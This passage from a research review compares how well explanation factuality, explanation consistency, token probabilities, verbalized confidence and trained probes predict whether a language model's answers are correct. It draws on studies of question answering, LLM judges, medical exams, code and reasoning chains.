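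| Model | Explanation first: factual, nonfactual | Answer first: factual, nonfactual |
|---|---|---|
| OPT | 34%, 16% | 57%, 9% |
| GPT-3 | 61%, 25% | 79%, 23% |
| InstructGPT | 67%, 35% | 93%, 14% |
| text-davinci-002 | 92%, 19% | 97%, 7% |

In all four models, factuality separated right answers from wrong ones better when the explanation came after the answer, even though an explanation written afterwards can't have helped the model find the answer. The likely reason is that the models then fitted their explanations to their answers. With the answer first, 81% to 96% of the explanations were consistent with it, compared with 47% to 85% with the explanation first. A model that has already named the wrong person usually has to invent a fact to justify the name, and the false fact is a sign that the answer is wrong. When it explains first, it can write two true statements and then name a person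 they don't support.

This advantage depends on the task. On HotpotQA, when InstructGPT gave its answer before its explanation, 73% of answers with a factual explanation were right, compared with 12% of those with a nonfactual one. When the explanation came first, the figures were 76% and 6%. Real passages contain more true statements that seem to support a wrong answer, so a model can more often justify that answer without inventing a statement.

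In the synthetic results, more accurate models did not always give more factual explanations. When the explanation came before the answer, OPT's explanations were factual 77% of the time and GPT-3's 59%, but GPT-3 got 47% of the questions right and OPT 30%. The most accurate model, text-davinci-002, did give the most factual explanations.

### Using explanations to correct answers

Ye and Durrett then tried to use this link without an answer key. In the synthetic task, a program can check whether an explanation is factual, meaning that each of its sentences appears in the passage. They went through InstructGPT's five most probable answers in order and chose the first one with a factual explanation. This raised accuracy from 52.4% to 74.8%.

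Ordinary text needs a cruder check. For e-SNLI, they calculated v, the share of the explanation's words that also appear in the first of the two sentences. They then combined it with p, the model's probabilities for the three possible answers:

new probabilities = softmax(W[p; v] + b)

Here W and b are numbers fitted to labelled examples, and softmax turns the results into probabilities that sum to one. Unlike a temperature, this correction can change which answer is most probable. They compared it with a version without v. InstructGPT's accuracy was 59.4% before either correction.

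| Labelled examples | Accuracy, probabilities alone | Accuracy, probabilities and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 64.4% | 64.2% |
| 64 | 65.4% | 65.8% |
| 96 | 65.4% | 67.6% |
| 128 | 65.4% | 68.5% |

With 128 examples, correcting the probabilities alone added 6.0 percentage points, and the explanation added another 3.1 points, about 8 of the 250 test answers. With 32 examples, the explanation added nothing. These are averages over five sets of prompt examples, with standard deviations of 1.2 to 2.6 points.

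The gain may also have little to do with the quality of the explanations. Ye and Durrett concede that factuality hardly applies to e-SNLI. An explanation of why two sentences are unrelated has to mention something the first sentence leaves out, as in "the woman may not be his grandmother", so its words may overlap less with that sentence. The correction could then be using v only to adjust how often the model gives each of the three answers.

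The HotpotQA result is better evidence. The researchers scored each sentence of the explanation by the largest proportion of its words found in any one paragraph, and used the lowest sentence score as the score for the whole explanation. They measured the model's accuracy on the questions it was most confident about, averaged over every possible confidence cut-off. With 64 labelled examples, adding the explanation score raised this average from 64.4 to 68.8. However, word overlap is a weak test of truth, since nearly all the words in the false claim that the manga had 64 chapters appear in the passage.

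### A newer model explains its classifications

A similar pattern appears in the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. In *Support-Contra Asymmetry in LLM Explanations*, Patil (2025) had R1 classify 25,000 film reviews (96.5% accuracy), 7,458 news items (84.7%) and 70,000 short descriptions of things such as albums and companies (96.9%), and explain its answers. Patil trained simple classifiers on the same tasks to find the words in each text that counted most for or against a label. R1's explanations of wrong answers mentioned more of the contradicting words than its explanations of right answers did.

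The meaning of this result depends on which label the words contradicted, and the paper describes that label in two ways. In one description, it is R1's own label. If so, R1's explanations of wrong answers cited evidence against those answers, which an attentive reader could notice. In the description of the experiments, it is the label that the simple classifier predicted. If that classifier correctly labels a news item "Business" and R1 labels it "Sports", words that suggest sport count as contradicting, and R1 has to cite some of them to justify its answer. The pattern would then show only that R1's explanations cite evidence for the answers it gives.

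Patil also removed words from the news items and had R1 classify them again. Accuracy was 87.7% with the contradicting words removed and 85.4% with randomly chosen words removed, so the contradicting words probably misled R1. But a user can't identify such words without a classifier trained on labelled examples, and that classifier's own predictions can already be used to check R1's answer.

### Right answers that the reasoning does not support

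On HotpotQA, InstructGPT rarely gave a right answer with a bad explanation. In *Beg to Differ*, Ovalle, Ross and colleagues (2025) looked for this combination in more than 65,000 chains of thought from six models. The models answered questions about history, government and other factual subjects in six languages. The researchers translated the reasoning into English and cut off the final answer. An evaluator model, Llama-4-Scout, then chose the option that the remaining reasoning supported. If its choice differed from the original answer, the researchers counted the reasoning as unsupportive.

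They published the rate for all answers and for wrong answers. Together with accuracy, these determine the rate for right answers, assuming all three figures cover the same responses. For Llama-4-Scout in English, 2.61% of all answers and 10.85% of wrong ones had unsupportive reasoning, and 87.06% of its answers were right. The rate for right answers is therefore

(2.61% − 0.1294 × 10.85%) / 0.8706 = 1.4%

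| Model and language | Accuracy | Unsupportive, right answers | Unsupportive, wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-4-Scout, English | 87.1% | 1.4% | 10.9% |
| Llama-4-Scout, Korean | 80.3% | 8.9% | 27.6% |
| Qwen3-32B, English | 87.0% | 1.2% | 8.9% |
| Qwen3-32B, Korean | 78.4% | 7.3% | 18.8% |
| Qwen3-32B-thinking, English | 88.1% | 0.6% | 3.4% |
| Qwen3-32B-thinking, Korean | 81.1% | 6.3% | 18.0% |

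In these rows, reasoning that does not support the answer is two to eight times as common with wrong answers as with right ones, although Ovalle and colleagues describe this mismatch as independent of correctness. Unsupportive reasoning is therefore some evidence of an error, but it is far from reliable. Llama-4-Scout's answers in Korean were right 84% of the time when the reasoning supported them and 57% of the time when it did not.

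The thinking version of Qwen3-32B, which reasons at greater length, suggests that better explanations don't necessarily make better signals. In English, only 3.4% of its wrong answers had reasoning that didn't support them, compared with 8.9% for the ordinary version. Its reasoning was more coherent even when the answer was wrong, so consistency distinguished right answers from wrong ones barely better than chance (AUROC 0.51).

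The low rates in the table are uncertain because the evaluator was not very reliable. On 24 chains of thought where two human annotators agreed, it chose the same option only 62.5% of the time. It may also have answered some questions correctly on its own, regardless of the reasoning. That would understate how often the reasoning supported wrong answers and how often it failed to support right ones. Translation errors could account for some of the higher rates in Korean.

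Reasoning can also support an answer but be invalid, which this test was not designed to detect. Quanta Magazine's July 2026 essay *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* describes two examples. Subbarao Kambhampati and his group at Arizona State University trained a model only on correct reasoning, but it still sometimes reached a correct solution through invalid steps. At the Santa Fe Institute, Melanie Mitchell's group found that reasoning models could do very well on carefully designed visual puzzles by using "surface-level 'shortcuts'" instead of more general reasoning. A shortcut gives the right answer only while new puzzles resemble the old ones, so a model can score well using reasoning that will fail on different puzzles.

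These examples show that right answers can come from bad reasoning, but not how often they do. Researchers on both sides of the debate told Quanta Magazine that failures on certain reasoning tasks, especially in smaller open models, may not appear in the newest systems.

### Correct explanations beside wrong answers

Cahlik, Alves and Kordik (2025), in *Reasoning-Grounded Natural Language Explanations for Language Models*, found a clear case of the opposite combination. They had language models imitate simple classifiers with known rules. In one task, the rule multiplies each of eight numbers by a fixed weight and adds the results. The class is 1 if the sum is above zero and 0 otherwise. With just two numbers, 0.5 and 0.8, and weights of 2 and −1, the sum would be 1.0 − 0.8 = 0.2, so the class would be 1.

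The models received either the command "ANSWER", which called for only the class, or the command "EXPLAIN", which called for the calculation followed by the class. They wrote each response without seeing the other. In one version, the models had to learn the rule from five solved examples whose explanations contained the weights. Across five models, 99% to 100% of the explanations ended in the right class, but only 46% to 52% of the answers were right, when guessing between the two classes would give about 50%.

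Reasoning closed the gap after further training. The researchers trained the models on one rule, with or without a short line of reasoning before both the answer and the explanation. They repeated this with a decision tree, a rule with up to seven yes-or-no comparisons in sequence. The table shows the results for Mistral 7B.

| Task and condition | Answers right | Explanations right | Answer and explanation agree |
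|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, solved examples only | 0.470 | 0.995 | 0.475 |
| Weighted sum, trained, no reasoning | 0.555 | 1.000 | 0.555 |
| Weighted sum, trained, with reasoning | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Decision tree, trained, no reasoning | 0.500 | 0.995 | 0.505 |
| Decision tree, trained, with reasoning | 0.845 | 0.840 | 0.995 |

The explanations were so accurate because the model did the calculation while writing them. When it had to answer at once, it could not work through the intermediate steps, so a good explanation did not indicate whether the separate answer was right. A user could still have found the errors by comparing the two, since the explanation was nearly always right and contradicted nearly every wrong answer.

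This check did not work in the decision tree task when the models reasoned first. About 16% of the answers were wrong, but almost every explanation agreed with its answer because the models had copied their reasoning, including its mistakes, into both. When the researchers changed steps in the reasoning of another model, Llama 3 8B, nearly all the changes appeared in both its answers and its explanations. To find an error, a reader would have to check each comparison against the tree.

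These tasks have exact rules and short calculations, so a program could grade every response. Few everyday questions are like this, but the same danger arises whenever an answer and an explanation share one chain of thought, because their agreement doesn't independently support the answer.

### Coherent reasons for wrong verdicts

Developers often use language models as judges that compare two responses and choose the better one. In *PRIMEAPE*, Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) tested twelve such judges on 2,205 pairs of responses in seven languages. Human annotators had already compared each pair for relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality. The judges chose response A, response B or a tie, and in some conditions wrote a rationale first.

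Two people per language then read a sample of 390 rationales in English, Norwegian and Urdu. They did not see the instruction or the two responses, and had to say which verdict each rationale supported. When the judge's verdict was wrong, the readers identified that wrong verdict from 87% of the rationales and the correct one from 2%. Most of the rest were unclear. A clearly argued rationale therefore did not guarantee a correct verdict.

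Across the twelve judges, those whose rationales more often supported their own verdicts also tended to be more accurate without rationales, with a rank correlation of 0.82. Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first on both measures. This could help someone choose a judge but not check a single verdict, because even good judges write coherent rationales for their errors.

The content of the rationales was somewhat more informative. Mikhailov and colleagues used another language model to compare each rationale with the human annotator's reasons for the same pair. Rationales for correct verdicts scored 36% to 39% for covering those reasons, compared with 21% to 23% for wrong verdicts. When the judges assessed all five criteria together, rationales for wrong verdicts also contradicted the human reasons more often (12.9% against 7.1%). As with InstructGPT, whether an explanation matched outside evidence was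 a more useful sign than whether it matched the answer. However, a user who had the human reasons would already know the human verdict.

A "wrong" answer here is one that disagrees with a single annotator's label, which a second person had reviewed, so the word is weaker than it is in mathematics. The annotators called 38% of the naturalness comparisons a tie, and some of the judges' disagreements with them may be reasonable differences in taste. This could explain some of the coherent rationales for wrong answers, since there may be a good case for either response.

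A model's separate responses can also be consistent with each other and still be wrong. In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) asked ten models to produce something with a particular property, such as a valid example of a medical concept, and later to judge whether it had that property. The models that agreed with themselves more often also repeated more mistakes from a collection of physician-confirmed clinical errors, even after the researchers accounted for scores on standard tests. With only ten models, the study is weak evidence that consistency causes mistakes, and it measured how often models repeat known errors rather than how often they err overall. Still, the result counts against using a model's agreement with itself as a safety check.

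### Self-criticism after an error

Lee (2026), in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, studied explanations that models wrote after learning the correct answers. Six models tried to match three short answers to an exam question about happiness with the students who wrote them, aged 17, 28 and 45. Lee then told the models the correct matches and asked what had led to their choices. She had chosen texts that contradict common assumptions about age, and the 17-year-old wrote the most formal one.

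She measured self-criticism by counting explanations that contained words such as "stereotype" and "stereotyping". The accuracy and confidence figures below come from sessions where the prompt didn't say where the texts came from, while the explanations also come from sessions with other prompts.

| Model | Accuracy | Average stated confidence | Explanations mentioning stereotypes |
|---|---|---|---|
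| Claude Fable 5 | 0.94 | 0.67 | 18 of 96 (19%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.76 | 0.87 | 10 of 52 (19%) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.63 | 0.64 | 16 of 114 (14%) |
| Grok 4.5 | 0.35 | 0.73 | 5 of 113 (4%) |
| GPT-4o | 0.25 | 0.86 | 2 of 114 (2%) |
| DeepSeek V4 | 0.23 | 0.88 | 68 of 114 (60%) |

DeepSeek V4 had the lowest accuracy and the highest confidence, and it mentioned stereotypes far more often than any other model. Lee concludes that the quality of a model's self-diagnosis does not correspond to the quality of its judgment. The evidence for this conclusion comes almost entirely from DeepSeek. Among the other five models, the more accurate ones mentioned stereotypes more often, apart from a near tie between the top two.

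The count is also a rough measure of self-criticism, because a model can mention stereotypes without blaming itself, and a model that made more mistakes has more to explain. DeepSeek V4 opened 108 of its 114 explanations by thanking the user, which no other model did, so its self-criticism may be partly politeness. The accuracy figures come from only three texts, chosen to be misleading, so they are weak evidence of how well these models guess ages in general.

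The study is still a useful warning for anyone who asks a model to explain a mistake, because a model can correctly identify the error and yet make it again in most of its other sessions. The model writes such an explanation only after someone has supplied the correct answer, so it can't help a user decide whether to accept the original one.

### What the grader has to know

The useful grades in these studies came from graders with information beyond the explanation. Ye and Durrett had the passage, Patil had classifiers trained on labelled texts, and Mikhailov and colleagues had the reasons humans gave for the same comparison. The readers of the judges' rationales saw only the rationales, and could tell which verdict each one favoured but not whether that verdict was right. Finding out whether ordinary readers notice bad explanations without an answer key requires separate experiments with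 readers.

In *An Expert-grounded benchmark of General Purpose LLMs in LCA*, Donaldson, Balaji and colleagues (2025) collected 168 reviews from 17 specialists in life cycle assessment, which estimates a product's environmental effects from raw material to waste. The specialists rated responses from eleven models for scientific accuracy and quality of explanation, each on a scale from 1 to 4.

Across the eleven models, average accuracy and explanation ratings have a correlation of 0.52. DeepSeek-R1's explanation rating is unreliable because the survey displayed its reasoning and final response as one text, which confused reviewers. Without that model, the correlation is 0.45, which could easily be due to chance with only ten models. Gemma 3 had the lowest accuracy rating, 2.11, but its explanation rating of 2.67 was higher than those of five other models.

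The same specialist rated both the answer and its explanation, so a good impression of the answer could have raised the explanation's rating and made the link look stronger than it is. The correlation is also between models. Most responses received only one review, so the researchers could not measure how much the specialists agreed with each other.

Using another language model as the grader avoids the shortage of experts, but the grader must be able to recognize bad reasons even when the answer is right. Mancoridis and Hitzig tested this by asking models to write a right answer with a deliberately flawed rationale, and then to judge what they had written. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the ten models averaged 0.58. GPT-4o scored 1.00, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.33 and GPT-5 scored −0.05. A low score can mean that the model overlooked the flaw in its rationale or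 that it failed to write a flawed one.

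## Comparisons of the signals as predictors of correctness

A false explanation is often a sign of a wrong answer, and chat models usually give right answers higher token probabilities than wrong ones. The studies behind these findings used different models and questions, so their figures can't show which signal predicts correctness better. That would require scoring both signals on the same answers.

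Predicting correctness from explanations also requires a way to score them without a human grader. Ye and Durrett used word overlap, which improved on token probabilities alone by only a few percentage points. Later researchers had the model assess its own explanations or measured how much the explanations changed from one attempt to the next.

### Turning explanations into a confidence score

Becker and Soatto (2024), in *Cycles of Thought*, start from the idea that an answer deserves confidence when plausible explanations support it and no other answer has any. Their method applies to multiple-choice questions. First, the model writes several explanations for a question q, and the researchers discard the answers that come with them. For each explanation eₙ, a second prompt presents the question as a premise and the explanation as a hypothesis, and asks whether the hypothesis is correct.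 The probability of "true" is the explanation's entailment probability, ρₙ. A third prompt contains the question and the explanation, and the researchers record the probability the model gives to each option. The confidence in option a is the weighted average of these probabilities:

p̂(a | q) = Σ (ρₙ / Σρ) × p(a | q, eₙ)

Suppose a model writes three explanations with entailment probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3. With each explanation in the prompt, it gives option B a probability of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.05, respectively. The confidence in B is the weighted average, (0.9 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.90 + 0.3 × 0.05) / 2.0 = 0.795. A plain average would be lower, at 0.633, because it would give the third explanation, which makes B unlikely, as much weight as the others.

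The method uses explanations and token probabilities together, so its success doesn't show that either is the better predictor. With equal weights, it would use a small sample of reasoning texts to estimate P(B | question), which is a sum over all possible reasoning texts. This estimate recovers uncertainty that is lost from the answer's token probability after a single chain of thought.

Becker and Soatto tested GPT-3.5 on up to 250 questions from each of five sets, covering common sense, popular misconceptions, medicine, law and physics. They tested GPT-4 on 100 questions per set. They used each signal to predict whether the same direct answers were right. The vote share in the table is a form of semantic confidence based on five sampled chains of thought. The new method also used five explanations.

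| Signal | GPT-3.5, AUROC | GPT-3.5, ECE | GPT-4, AUROC | GPT-4, ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbalized confidence | 0.610 | 0.266 | 0.671 | 0.144 |
| Verbalized confidence, several guesses | 0.619 | 0.162 | 0.731 | 0.139 |
| Token probability | 0.742 | 0.304 | 0.797 | 0.144 |
| Vote share | 0.789 | 0.150 | 0.801 | 0.137 |
| Weighted explanations | 0.800 | 0.189 | 0.859 | 0.139 |

Weighted explanations had the highest average AUROC for both models. For GPT-3.5, the vote share was almost as good, so most of the advantage over token probability probably came from sampling several responses. The lead over the vote share was larger for GPT-4, but GPT-4 made few errors on which to measure it. It got 92% of the physics questions right, so the AUROC on that set depends on about eight wrong answers.

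The results differed for calibration, where the vote share had the lowest ECE for GPT-3.5 and the five signals were within 0.007 of each other for GPT-4. Becker and Soatto give ECE little weight because calibration on one set of questions may not carry over to another. The same caution applies to AUROC, because it ranged from 0.736 to 0.853 across the five sets for GPT-3.5 with weighted explanations.

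### Whether the quality of the explanation matters

Becker and Soatto tested whether GPT-3.5 assigns higher probability to explanations of right answers than to explanations of wrong ones. They had it explain why a given option could be correct, using both right and wrong options from TruthfulQA, and took the average log-probability per token of each explanation. The average was slightly higher for right options, but the two distributions overlapped so much that the measure barely separated them. This makes sense for questions about misconceptions, since a familiar false argument is as easy to predict as a true one.

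Entailment probability worked somewhat better. Some explanations of wrong options had distinctly low values, although many did not. On MMLU questions, the researchers also tried asking whether an explanation was the most likely one, or whether it completely described the question. Neither prompt separated explanations of correct options from explanations of wrong ones. In all these tests the model was defending an option given in the prompt, so the results may not hold for explanations of answers it chose itself.

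Even the entailment weights contributed little to the final score. In a test of the method's components with GPT-3.5, the full method had an average AUROC of 0.811, compared with 0.805 when every explanation had equal weight. The 0.811 includes a law result that matches a variant of the method with a step-by-step prompt. With the ordinary version's result, the average would be 0.800. Weighting the votes by entailment gave 0.767, below the 0.789 for the ordinary vote share. The method therefore seems to work because it averages the model's answer probabilities over several explanations, and there is no clear evidence that giving more weight to good explanations helps.

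The method in *Cycles of Thought* did worse when the model wrote its answer before the explanation. The average AUROC for GPT-3.5 fell from 0.800 to 0.766, and ECE rose from 0.189 to 0.249. Ye and Durrett found the reverse, but they checked the explanations for false statements. The method in *Cycles of Thought* instead puts the explanation back into the prompt, and an explanation written to defend an answer tends to raise that answer's probability whether or not the answer is right.

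### Stable explanations

Another approach leaves out token probabilities and measures whether a model keeps giving the same reasons. Tanneru, Agarwal and Lakkaraju (2024), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Natural Language Explanations of Large Language Models*, did this in two ways. They either paraphrased each question ten times and collected a chain of thought for each version, or sampled five chains for the original wording. They compared each new chain with the original one, counting a step as matched if a separate language model judged that it and some step in the other chain entailed each other:

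agreement = (matched steps in chain 1 + matched steps in chain 2) / (all steps in both chains)

If two steps of a three-step chain and both steps of a two-step chain have a match, the agreement between the chains is 4/5 = 0.8. An explanation's stability is its average agreement with the new chains.

Tanneru and colleagues conclude that right answers have more stable explanations, but their statistical tests support this only for InstructGPT on maths problems. They used 100 questions from each of three sets of maths problems and two sets of common-sense questions. For InstructGPT, the difference between right and wrong answers was significant at the 5% level in four of ten comparisons, and all four were on maths problems. For GPT-3.5, it was significant in none of ten, and in three of those the wrong answers had the more stable explanations. Tests on samples of 100 questions could easily miss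 a small difference, so these results don't rule out a link.

The researchers also asked the models how confident they were in their explanations. The models' stated confidence averaged 94% and varied too little to be useful for telling explanations apart.

The study didn't compare stability with token probabilities or report an AUROC. Stability may also overlap with semantic confidence. Two chains that reach different answers to a maths problem must differ in at least one step, so the measure partly captures disagreement between the answers.

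### Token probability and verbalized confidence on medical exams

The clearest evidence in favour of token probabilities comes from medicine. In *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions*, Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2025) gave nine models 2,522 questions from the United States medical licensing exam. The prompt asked for the letter of the correct answer and a confidence from 0 to 100, with no other comment. They compared this verbalized confidence with the token probability of the answer letter.

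| Model | AUROC, verbalized confidence | AUROC, token probability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.52 | 0.70 |
| GPT-4 | 0.61 | 0.82 |
| GPT-4o | 0.70 | 0.87 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.56 | 0.73 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.58 | 0.84 |
| Phi-3-Mini | 0.51 | 0.71 |
| Phi-3-Medium | 0.57 | 0.76 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.60 | 0.74 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.56 | 0.76 |

Token probability predicted correctness better than verbalized confidence for every model, by at least 0.14 in AUROC. Verbalized confidence did badly because the models nearly always wrote a multiple of five above 80. GPT-3.5, for instance, was at least 98% confident in 95% of its right answers and 91% of its wrong ones. In each family the more accurate model had the higher AUROC, as Plaut and colleagues also found on other multiple-choice questions.

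When Llama 3.1 70B gave its answer letter a probability above 0.99, which it did for about half the questions, it was right 96% of the time. Below that cut-off, it was right 59% of the time. With the best cut-off for its verbalized confidence, it was right 82% of the time above the cut-off and 58% below. Bentegeac and colleagues chose the cut-offs using the same questions they tested them on, so results on new questions would probably be slightly worse. For four of the models, including GPT-4o, the best cut-off for token probability rounded to 100%. Users of those models would need the probabilities to several decimal places, because the useful differences are between numbers such as 0.998 and 0.9999.

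Token probabilities also had the lower Brier score for every model, but their calibration was much weaker than their discrimination. Gemma 2 9B's token probabilities scored 0.35, worse than the 0.24 from always forecasting the model's accuracy of about 60%. GPT-4o's scored 0.09, barely better than the 0.098 from always forecasting its accuracy of 89%. For some of the larger models, verbalized confidence had a lower calibration error than token probabilities.

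The advantage in telling correct answers from incorrect ones held on four other exam sets in English, Chinese and French. Token probabilities were much less informative for small models on the exam from mainland China, with an AUROC of 0.56 for Phi-3-Mini and 0.59 for Llama 3.1 8B. Bentegeac and colleagues think these models saw too little Chinese text in training.

These models answered with a single letter, the format in which token probabilities should do best. They wrote no reasoning, so the study provides no evidence about explanations. All nine models date from 2024 or earlier.

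Newer models may state their confidence more accurately. *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models* (Boie, Reis and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 2,000 medical questions from 20 specialties. The models explained their answers before rating their certainty. Average expected calibration error (ECE) was lowest for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (0.060) and GPT-5 (0.063) and highest for GPT-4o (0.127).

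Some of that improvement comes from accuracy alone. If Gemini 2.5 had rated every answer 100% certain, its ECE would have equaled its error rate of 0.096, almost the same as its actual ECE of 0.094. Claude Sonnet 4.5's ECE was clearly lower than its error rate of 0.114, so it must have rated a good share of its answers below 100%. Boie and colleagues did not report AUROC or record token probabilities, so their results can't show whether the newer models have closed the gap in discrimination.

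### Finding errors in code

Token probabilities did much worse at finding mistakes in computer programs. In *Localized Calibrated Uncertainty in Code Language Models*, Gros and Devanbu (2025) had GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B write programs for 1,775 problems and ran each program against test cases. When a program failed, stronger models looked for the smallest change that would make it pass. Gros and Devanbu counted the lines that had to change as wrong and all others as right.

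The researchers took the lowest token probability in a line as the confidence in that line. They compared this with the model's own rating of each line, with a score based on how much of the program stayed the same across several samples, and with probes, which are small classifiers trained on a model's internal activations. Their main measure was the Brier skill score:

skill = (B_constant − B_signal) / B_constant

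B_constant is the Brier score of a forecast that assigns every line a probability equal to the overall share of correct lines. Skill is 1 for a perfect signal, 0 for the constant forecast, and negative for anything worse than the constant forecast. The "rescaled" columns show the skill after the researchers fitted a two-parameter correction to known results.

| Signal, per line | GPT-4o: AUROC | Skill | Skill, rescaled | Qwen: AUROC | Skill | Skill, rescaled |
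|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.61 | −0.34 | 0.03 | 0.55 | −1.18 | 0.01 |
| Agreement between samples | 0.72 | −0.13 | 0.13 | 0.72 | 0.01 | 0.13 |
| Verbalized confidence | 0.75 | −0.18 | 0.17 | 0.71 | −0.72 | 0.10 |
| Probe, 0.5B model | 0.76 | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.82 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| Probe, 7B model | 0.78 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.29 | 0.33 |

For GPT-4o, the token probabilities had a Brier score 34% higher than that of the constant forecast. Rescaling reduced their ECE from 0.29 to 0.01 but raised their skill only to 0.03. It had moved nearly all the values close to the average, so they were calibrated but almost useless. This is more serious than the usual problem with chat models, whose probabilities are badly calibrated but still rank answers well.

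Verbalized confidence was clearly better than token probability here, the reverse of the medical result. This is probably because the same line of code can be written correctly in many ways. A token can have a low probability because another variable name would have worked equally well, and scoring a line by its lowest token probability makes the score especially sensitive to such choices. An exam letter can't be worded another way, so its probability mainly reflects the choice of answer. Verbalized confidence also avoids the problem, because it rates whether the finished line is correct, not how likely the model was to write it that way.

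The labels are imperfect, since a faulty program may have several possible repairs and the smallest one doesn't always change the code a programmer would call the mistake. But all the signals were scored against the same labels, so the labels' flaws can't easily explain why token probability came last.

### Token confidence and the length of the reasoning

Long chains of thought raise another problem. Mallappa (2026), in *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?*, examined DeepConf, a method for picking the better chains when a model has sampled several for the same problem. DeepConf computes a confidence at every token from the 20 most likely candidates:

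c = −(1/20) × Σ ln pⱼ

The value of c is high when one candidate has nearly all the probability, because the others then have tiny probabilities with large negative logarithms. For example, if the top candidate has a probability of 0.99 and the other 19 share the rest equally, c is 7.2. If the top candidate's probability is only 0.50, c is 3.5. DeepConf averages c over a sliding window of 2,048 tokens and uses the lowest average as the score for the chain.

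Mallappa sampled 16 chains per problem from a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model, using 200 competition problems from MATH500 and 300 grade-school problems from GSM8K. The AUROC in this study is the chance that a right chain scores higher than a wrong one for the same problem. It therefore covers only problems with both right and wrong chains, which left 31 from MATH500 and 96 from GSM8K.

| Ranking of the chains | AUROC, MATH500 | AUROC, GSM8K |
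|---|---|---|
| DeepConf score | 0.585 | 0.625 |
| Shortest chain first | 0.715 | 0.636 |
| DeepConf score with length removed | 0.486 | 0.520 |

Ranking the chains by length predicted correctness better than DeepConf on MATH500 and about as well on GSM8K. To remove the effect of length, Mallappa predicted each score from the chain's length and subtracted the prediction. The remainder was no better than chance on either set, though the uncertainty is wide for MATH500 (0.372 to 0.607).

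Part of the reason is statistical. The lowest average in a long chain tends to be lower than in a short one, just as the coldest day of a decade is usually colder than the coldest day of a year. Mallappa confirmed this within single chains, varying only how much of the text was included. On MATH500, the lowest average fell by 0.74 as the included part grew from 2,048 to 6,144 tokens. When Mallappa shuffled the tokens, it fell by only 0.15, because confidence in real chains drifts slowly and stays low for long stretches.

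After correction for length, confidence still fluctuated more from one token to the next in wrong chains, but this predicted correctness only weakly, with an AUROC of about 0.55 on both sets. Dropping low-scoring chains before a majority vote did not consistently improve accuracy, whichever score was used.

These results come from one small model, and the DeepConf paper reported gains with much larger models on harder problems. They also concern confidence over the whole chain, so they don't bear directly on the probability of the final answer. But anyone who finds that token confidence predicts correctness in long reasoning should check whether length predicts it just as well. Users without access to probabilities can still see length, as well as words such as "Wait" that models use when returning to an earlier step. Mallappa found such words slightly more often in wrong chains (6.7 against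 5.8 per thousand tokens on MATH500).

### Predictors trained on past answers

The probes were the best signals in the code study, which suggests that token probabilities and verbalized confidence leave out much of the available information. For Qwen's lines of code, the AUROC was 0.55 with token probability, 0.71 with verbalized confidence and 0.83 with a probe trained on the model's own activations. Most of the useful information must have been in the code itself, because another probe got 0.82 from the activations of a much smaller model that had only processed the finished code. The first probe's result is therefore weak evidence that Qwen has hidden knowledge of its mistakes.

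The GPT-4o results support this. OpenAI doesn't publish that model's activations, so both probes used the activations of Qwen models processing GPT-4o's code. Trained on a record of which lines GPT-4o had got right and wrong, the probes predicted its errors better than its own probabilities or ratings did.

That record has to resemble the new task. Gros and Devanbu trained the probes on three of their four sets of problems and tested them on the fourth. For GPT-4o's lines, both probes had an AUROC of 0.55 on HumanEval+, a set of short, self-contained functions, while token probability had 0.70. On RepoCod, a set of tasks from real software projects, the probes had 0.66 and 0.63, and token probability had 0.63. For Qwen's code, the probes kept more of their advantage, although on RepoCod the 7B probe (0.57) did no better than token probability (0.58).

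In *LLM Microscope*, Liu, Jain and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to predict from a model's internal states whether its answer to a factual question was right. They used six models with 3 to 13 billion parameters. Some classifiers used the activations at the first token of the answer, before the model had written the rest. Others used the logit lens, which converts the state at each layer into probabilities for the next token. The table gives the share of correct predictions on TriviaQA. "Always the same guess" means predicting the more common outcome every time.

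| Model | Always the same guess | Verbalized confidence | Logit lens | Activations, best layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3 8B | 0.699 | 0.789 | 0.782 | 0.759 |
| LLaMA 2 13B | 0.591 | 0.599 | 0.779 | 0.679 |
| LLaMA 2 7B | 0.621 | 0.634 | 0.776 | 0.702 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.735 | 0.762 | 0.774 | 0.785 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.567 | 0.727 | 0.751 | 0.782 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.565 | 0.652 | 0.729 | 0.749 |

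Liu and colleagues summarize the accuracy of their classifiers as about 75%, but the improvement over always making the same guess varied by model. For LLaMA 2 13B, the logit lens was 19 percentage points better than this baseline, while verbalized confidence was barely better. For Gemma 2 9B, the best classifier gained only 5 points. For LLaMA 3 8B, verbalized confidence worked slightly better than either classifier.

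The success of the logit-lens features shows that a classifier trained on thousands of graded answers can get more information from a model's internal states than the model's written output contains. Because these features are themselves token probabilities, computed at many layers instead of just the last, their success is not evidence that token probabilities lack the information a user needs.

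The table below lists the comparisons in which all the signals were used to predict the correctness of the same answers, lines of code or reasoning chains.

| Study | Task | Signals | Metric and result | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Becker and Soatto | Five multiple-choice sets, GPT-3.5 | Token probability; verbalized; vote share; weighted explanations | AUROC: 0.742; 0.610; 0.789; 0.800 | Weighted explanations, narrowly |
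| Becker and Soatto | Same | Same | ECE: 0.304; 0.266; 0.150; 0.189 | Vote share |
| Becker and Soatto | Five multiple-choice sets, GPT-4 | Same | AUROC: 0.797; 0.671; 0.801; 0.859 | Weighted explanations |
| Becker and Soatto | Same | Same | ECE: 0.144; 0.144; 0.137; 0.139 | None clearly |
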